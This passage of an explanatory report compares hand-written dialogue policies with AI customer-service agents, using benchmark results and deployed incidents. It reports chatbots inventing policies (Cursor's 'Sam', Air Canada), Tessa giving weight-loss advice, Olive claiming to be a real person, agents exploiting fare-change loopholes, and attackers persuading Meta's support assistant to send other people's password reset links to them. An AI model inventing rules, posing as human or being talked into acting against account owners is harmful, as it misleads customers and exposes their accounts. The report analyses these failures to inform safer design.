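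A hand-written flow could contain the same loophole if it had one branch for changing cabins and another for changing flights, because a customer could use them in turn. But the customer would have to think of this, while an agent may suggest it to every customer who asks. In either design, the airline can close the loophole for certain by recording the original fare and having the booking software reject flight changes on any ticket first sold as basic economy.

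### Whether stronger models need less structure

Better agents have fewer failures for structure to prevent, so the gains in percentage points tend to be smaller. On the airline tasks, PolicyGuard raised pass^4 by 16 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 12 for GPT-5.4 and 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which already scored 72% without it. But the gains were similar as a share of the tasks that each agent had failed at least once, at 22% for GPT-5.4, 23% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21% for Sonnet 4.6.

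PolicyGuide's results on the same tasks show a smaller proportional benefit for the strongest agent, Sonnet 4.6. PolicyGuide eliminated 21% of that agent's failures, compared with 30% for GPT-5.4 and 38% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Sonnet figure represents only three tasks, so it could easily have been higher or lower. In JourneyBench, which used models from 2024, the step-by-step design removed about 35% of the shortfall for GPT-4o, 38% for GPT-4o-mini and 44% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 10% for Llama 3.3. A weak model may be unable to carry out even a single step reliably, a problem that guidance about the order of steps cannot fix.

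These comparisons mix models from different companies, and several date from about the same time. A better test would run the same guide on successive versions of one model. It would also include the phone tasks, on which *PolicyGuide* tested only GPT-5.4 and reported a suspiciously low score for the unguided agent.

The kind of structure also matters. ToolGuard's code raised GPT-5.4's pass^4 by 6 points and lowered Sonnet 4.6's by 14. A crude rule lowers a strong agent's score more because more of the actions the rule blocks would have been correct.

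Stronger models do not reduce the need for written rules, and may benefit more from them. Removing the airline policy lowered GPT-4o's score by 22 points, but lowered the much weaker GPT-3.5's by only about 1, from 10.8% to 9.6%, because GPT-3.5 could barely use the rules. Opus 4.5 used them well enough to find a gap that the benchmark's designers had missed.

Each time a railway changes models, it can run the same test conversations with and without the guide to see whether it still needs one. If the new model does as well without the guide, the railway can drop it and save the $0.40. The same test would not justify removing the identity check from the refund software, because the check costs almost nothing to run and prevents failures too rare to show up in a few hundred conversations.

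## What failures in deployed chatbots show

When a chatbot fails a customer, somebody loses money, time or an account. The company sometimes discloses which part of the chatbot went wrong, but journalists often guess. Two widely reported "AI" failures, at Air Canada and at the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, may have come from sentences that staff wrote in advance.

### A refund that Air Canada did not offer

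In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets for about C$1,640 and applied for the reduced fare within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy excludes claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

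Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Its decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), treats the case as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement made without reasonable care, reasonable reliance on that statement and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

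Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, though commentators often cite the case as an example of a language model inventing a policy. For instance, an executive quoted by Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, lists it among "hallucinating" chatbots. Some details suggest, but do not prove, that the answer was prewritten. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the answer named a form and a deadline, as prewritten answers tend to. An employee later told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, which suggests that somebody could edit the text.

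If the answer was prewritten, a hand-written policy did not prevent the failure. A better safeguard would have been to have the web page and the chatbot display the same copy of the refund rule. If a model composed the answer, using a sentence approved by someone who knew the rule would have prevented the error.

The legal result was the same in either case. Sookman (2024), a legal commentator, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, note that the decision does not bind South African courts but think its reasoning could persuade them. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never showed them to the tribunal, so the decision doesn't settle whether a clearly written term could protect a company.

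Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots* reports that Australia's consumer regulator has warned companies about misleading answers from AI. A bot that wrongly tells a shopper they have no right to a refund could put the retailer in breach of consumer law. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority published guidance in March 2026 on consumer law and AI agents, including agents that process refunds.

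### Tessa before and after its upgrade

Tessa was a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders. Psychologists wrote its conversations with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. The company X2AI, later known as Cass, ran the chatbot.

The scripted version had some benefit in a randomised trial of 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) reports that concerns about weight and shape fell by about 0.2 standard deviations more in the chatbot group than in a waiting-list group, a small effect that lasted six months. The odds of not having an eating disorder at six months were about twice as high with the chatbot (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). Depression and anxiety did not change measurably. Women on the waiting list got no programme, so the trial cannot show whether the same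 material would have worked as well on a web page.

The scripts also went wrong in ways their writers had not foreseen. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) reviewed transcripts containing 52,129 comments from 2,409 users.

| What the user wrote | What the bot did | What the team changed |
|---|---|---|
| That they hated their appearance and had no friends | Praised them for recognising their great qualities | Added replies for negative answers |
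| "Don't eat", as a healthy-eating goal | Congratulated them on their hard work | Replaced the praise with neutral thanks, which still ignored the problem |
| That talking badly about their body was only "hurting myself" | Asked about suicidal thoughts, then went round in a loop | Kept the crisis check, in case a user was really at risk |
| "I could change the subject", as a way to avoid such talk | Took this as a command and left the exercise | Switched off the command |

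Changes to this chatbot's policy did not always have predictable effects, even though writing a policy by hand is supposed to ensure that. After a new reminder went out across the system in January 2020, some users who typed "STOP" kept getting messages. Repairing the policy took fairly little work, with no more than 60 hours of transcript review over six months, plus meetings and the time to make the changes. From 10 March 2020 the team checked another 26,305 lines of users' comments and found only minor errors. However, the same people wrote and judged the repairs, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether users noticed an improvement.

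Tessa combined rules with a learned component that classified answers as positive, negative or unsure. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* cites the misplaced praise as evidence that the bot was "not truly rule-based". This gets the cause wrong, since Chan and colleagues describe the praise as a standard scripted reply and the classifier as part of the remedy.

In 2022 Cass added a feature to Tessa that used generative AI to answer questions. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had herself had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It suggested "healthy eating habits" and, when she asked for more, gave her a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that NEDA took Tessa down within a day of getting her screenshots. NEDA had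 recently announced that it was closing its human-staffed helpline, so callers lost both services.

The original scripts would almost certainly have prevented this conversation, because they contained no such advice and the bot could not write its own. But NEDA believed it still had the scripted bot. Its chief executive said Cass never told the charity about the change, while Cass's founder said the contract covered it. Either way, the charity had no effective control over updates to a system it was recommending to people who were ill. A test conversation after each update might have caught the problem, as might a contract requiring NEDA's approval before the bot could give unscripted replies.

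The source of the text in an earlier complaint is less clear, because people with access to the system publicly disagreed about who wrote it. In October 2022, another specialist reported that Tessa was urging her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Cass's founder said this text was scripted and had nothing to do with generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original team, denied that the team had written it.

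Scripted bots are still used in this field. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (2026) reports high satisfaction with one, but only among users who answered the survey.

### Cursor's one-device rule

In April 2025 users of Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them emailed customer support, a chatbot called "Sam" replied that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature", although the company had no such rule.

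The user had no reason to suspect either fact. Other users took the email as official confirmation of a new policy, according to CCStartup (2025), which reposted an Ars Technica report. Many programmers work on several machines, and some announced that they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder, then wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy," as eWeek reports, and apologised.

The logouts came from a timing bug on slow connections, according to Particle.news' *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations*. This is a weaker source because it is an aggregator's summary. It also reports that the company offered refunds and began to label AI-written replies.

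The bot failed in composing its answer. It was asked about a fault that the company had not yet diagnosed, and it produced a plausible explanation. A hand-written policy with approved answers would not have contained a one-device rule. It would not have explained the logouts either, because nobody had written an answer for a new bug. The customer would have got an irrelevant reply or, in a well-designed flow, a member of staff, and either is better than a false rule that makes people cancel.

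An action mask or a check on function calls would have had nothing to block, because the bot only sent an email. A second model that compared each reply with the company's written policies might have flagged the device limit, which no policy mentioned, but only if it treated unsupported statements as errors. Labelling the reply as AI-written gives the customer a reason to ask again, but does not make the reply correct.

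### Olive's mother

In February 2026, Woolworths customers complained about Olive, the company's shopping assistant. When one customer gave a date of birth, Olive "started rambling about how its mother was born in the same year", according to RNZ (2026). Others reported that Olive played fake typing sounds and claimed to be a real person.

Woolworths said that a member of staff had written Olive's birthday lines several years earlier to make it more personable, and that the company had now removed them. University of Sydney (2026) suggests that Olive was following an old decision tree, in which anything resembling a date of birth triggered a "fun fact". Many reports had linked the lines to Olive's recent upgrade with Google's Gemini models, and the AI Incident Database includes the upgrade in the title of *Incident 1393*.

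The company's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Its statement, quoted at length in Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats*, covers "responses about birthdays". But one customer's relative had heard about the mother's "angry voice", which would be unusual in a birthday greeting. The statement also doesn't explain why lines written years ago caused complaints only in 2026. The upgrade may have changed when they played.

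Olive also gave unclear or wrong answers about prices, which matter more to shoppers than its remarks about relatives. In one test, it checked whether an item was in stock and explained pickup fees instead of giving the price. These look like failures of the newer system, but Woolworths has not published enough detail to confirm this. A written rule is an obvious remedy for the price errors, since the bot can look up the price and insert it in a fixed sentence. With the birthday lines, the written text was itself the fault, so Woolworths could delete them once it knew where they were.

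### Customers who cannot reach a person

Scripted bots most often fail when a customer has a problem that is not on the menu and every choice leads back to the menu. Newspapers rarely report this failure because it is so mundane. The best evidence comes from *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). By then, all ten of the largest US commercial banks had chatbots, about 98 million people had used one in 2022, and much of the industry relied on simple rules.

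The report quotes complaints to the bureau. One person received a demand for a debt they said they did not owe, and the collector's chatbot repeatedly told them to log in to an account they did not have. Another tried to make a credit-card payment on the day it was due, got stuck in a loop with the virtual assistant and expected a late fee. The CFPB calls these "doom loops". It also warns that a bot may recognise a dispute only if the customer uses particular words. That is a legal problem for a bank that must investigate disputes, and it is hardest on people with limited English.

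A hand-written policy probably caused the trouble in these cases, and a better one would fix it. The refund flow described earlier, for example, passes the customer to staff after three failed attempts to find a booking. A developer can also search a flow for places where customers get stuck. The debt collector's flow may well have had a route to an employee after login, so a search for any route from the first step to a person would succeed. To find the problem, the developer has to delete the "logged in" arrow, which some customers can never take, and then check whether those customers can still reach a person.

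Some companies may not want that route. The CFPB cites an estimate that chatbots save about $0.70 per customer interaction, and suggests that companies may be deliberately replacing staff with automation to raise revenue. Automated systems may be less likely to waive a fee, for example. Training would not remove such a loop if the reward penalized each transfer to staff but did not account for customers who gave up.

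The complaints show how people get stuck but not how often. The bureau also cites a survey in which 80% of people who had used a chatbot felt more frustrated afterwards and 78% needed to speak to a person because the chatbot had failed. It gives no comparable figures for people who waited in a telephone queue. The complaints also do not always make clear whether the customer was dealing with a rule-based bot, a language model or an employee reading from a script.

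More recent evidence is weaker. In Hindustan Times' *'AI won'*, a customer describes spending 20 minutes with a bot over an ₹820 refund, with no way to reach a person. The newspaper had not verified the story. The bot's replies, such as "I'm on top of it", could have come from a script or a language model, so the problem may persist with newer technology.

### Password resets for the wrong people

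All these bots failed mainly through what they told people or by not letting them leave. The best-documented case of a customer-service bot taking a harmful action happened at Meta in 2026.

Meta's AI support assistant for people locked out of Instagram could send password reset links. Attackers asked it to send links for other people's accounts to their own email addresses, and it did. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) records 20,225 people affected by the breach, which began on 17 April and was discovered by Meta on 31 May. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the attackers briefly defaced accounts including the Obama White House's, and that they said the method failed on accounts that required a second proof of identity.

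There are two explanations for the failure. In its letter to those affected, Meta (2026) says the assistant "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code, which did not check that the email address belonged to the account. Ian Goldin, a security researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, says chatbots, like support staff, are eager to help and open to persuasion.

Both may be partly right, but the missing check matters more. If the code sends reset links only to an address already on the account, an attacker can't redirect them by manipulating the model. Without that check, a rigid menu with the prompt "Where should we send the link?" would have been just as unsafe. A hand-written dialogue policy was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent the breach. A hand-written condition in the software that sends the link would have prevented it, as in Lim and colleagues' banking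 experiment.

Meta disabled the assistant and removed the code that let it reset accounts, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. Meta also said that it was checking its other chatbots. Switching the assistant off protects accounts but brings back an older problem. US state attorneys general complained in NAAG's *Policy Letter to Meta on Account Takeover* (2024) that victims of account theft could not get help. One business owner quoted in the letter had tried messages and the help centre's forms and got no answer.

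A chatbot's offer is partly words and partly action, because it can commit a company to a payment. In 2026 a BMW dealership in Toronto withdrew an offer to buy back a customer's car, blaming its chatbot, and later reinstated the offer (*Dealership revoked offer to buy back customer's BMW, blaming wayward AI chatbot*, 2026). *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a British business whose chatbot reportedly made up an 80% discount for a customer who then ordered more than £8,000 of goods. The only source for that story is an anonymous Reddit post. The article argues that courts should apply the existing rule of apparent authority, under which a business can be bound by someone who reasonably seems to speak for it.

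A limit in the checkout software could stop such an order from going through, but the company might still owe the customer the discount. To prevent the dispute, the company has to control what the bot offers, for instance by letting it quote only discounts that the pricing software returns.

### What the published cases leave out

Counting news stories would exaggerate the share of failures that come from generated text, because news reports favour failures that make a good screenshot. A bot that talks about its mother gets international coverage, but when a bot sends thousands of people back to the same menu, the result is a few complaints to a regulator. Other failures never come to light because the customer doesn't know that the answer was wrong, and Moffatt found out only because Air Canada refused to pay.

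The cases also don't establish how often chatbots fail. By October 2022 customers had used Erica, Bank of America's assistant, more than a billion times, according to the CFPB. If one interaction in a million had gone badly wrong, there would have been at least 1,000 failures. In a bot with 100,000 conversations, 1,000 failures would mean that one in 100 went wrong. Cursor has not published how many of Sam's emails were correct, so it is unclear whether the bot was less accurate than a human employee. Tessa's scripted version is unusual in having a count. Its crisis check went off nine times in 52,129 comments, though Chan and colleagues do not report how many of those were false alarms.

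Companies also have reasons to describe their systems selectively. Meta's and Woolworths's explanations protect the reputation of their AI because they attribute the fault to ordinary code or old text. Cass had to admit that it had upgraded its system in order to blame the upgrade. Outsiders can seldom check these accounts, and without the logs they cannot tell whether language understanding, the dialogue policy or the company's data failed first.

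None of these companies has reported using a dialogue policy trained by reinforcement learning for its own task, so the cases are not evidence that such policies fail either more or less often than hand-written ones. Even if Orange's telephone service ran for years without a scandal, we would learn little about a policy with more freedom to choose its actions.
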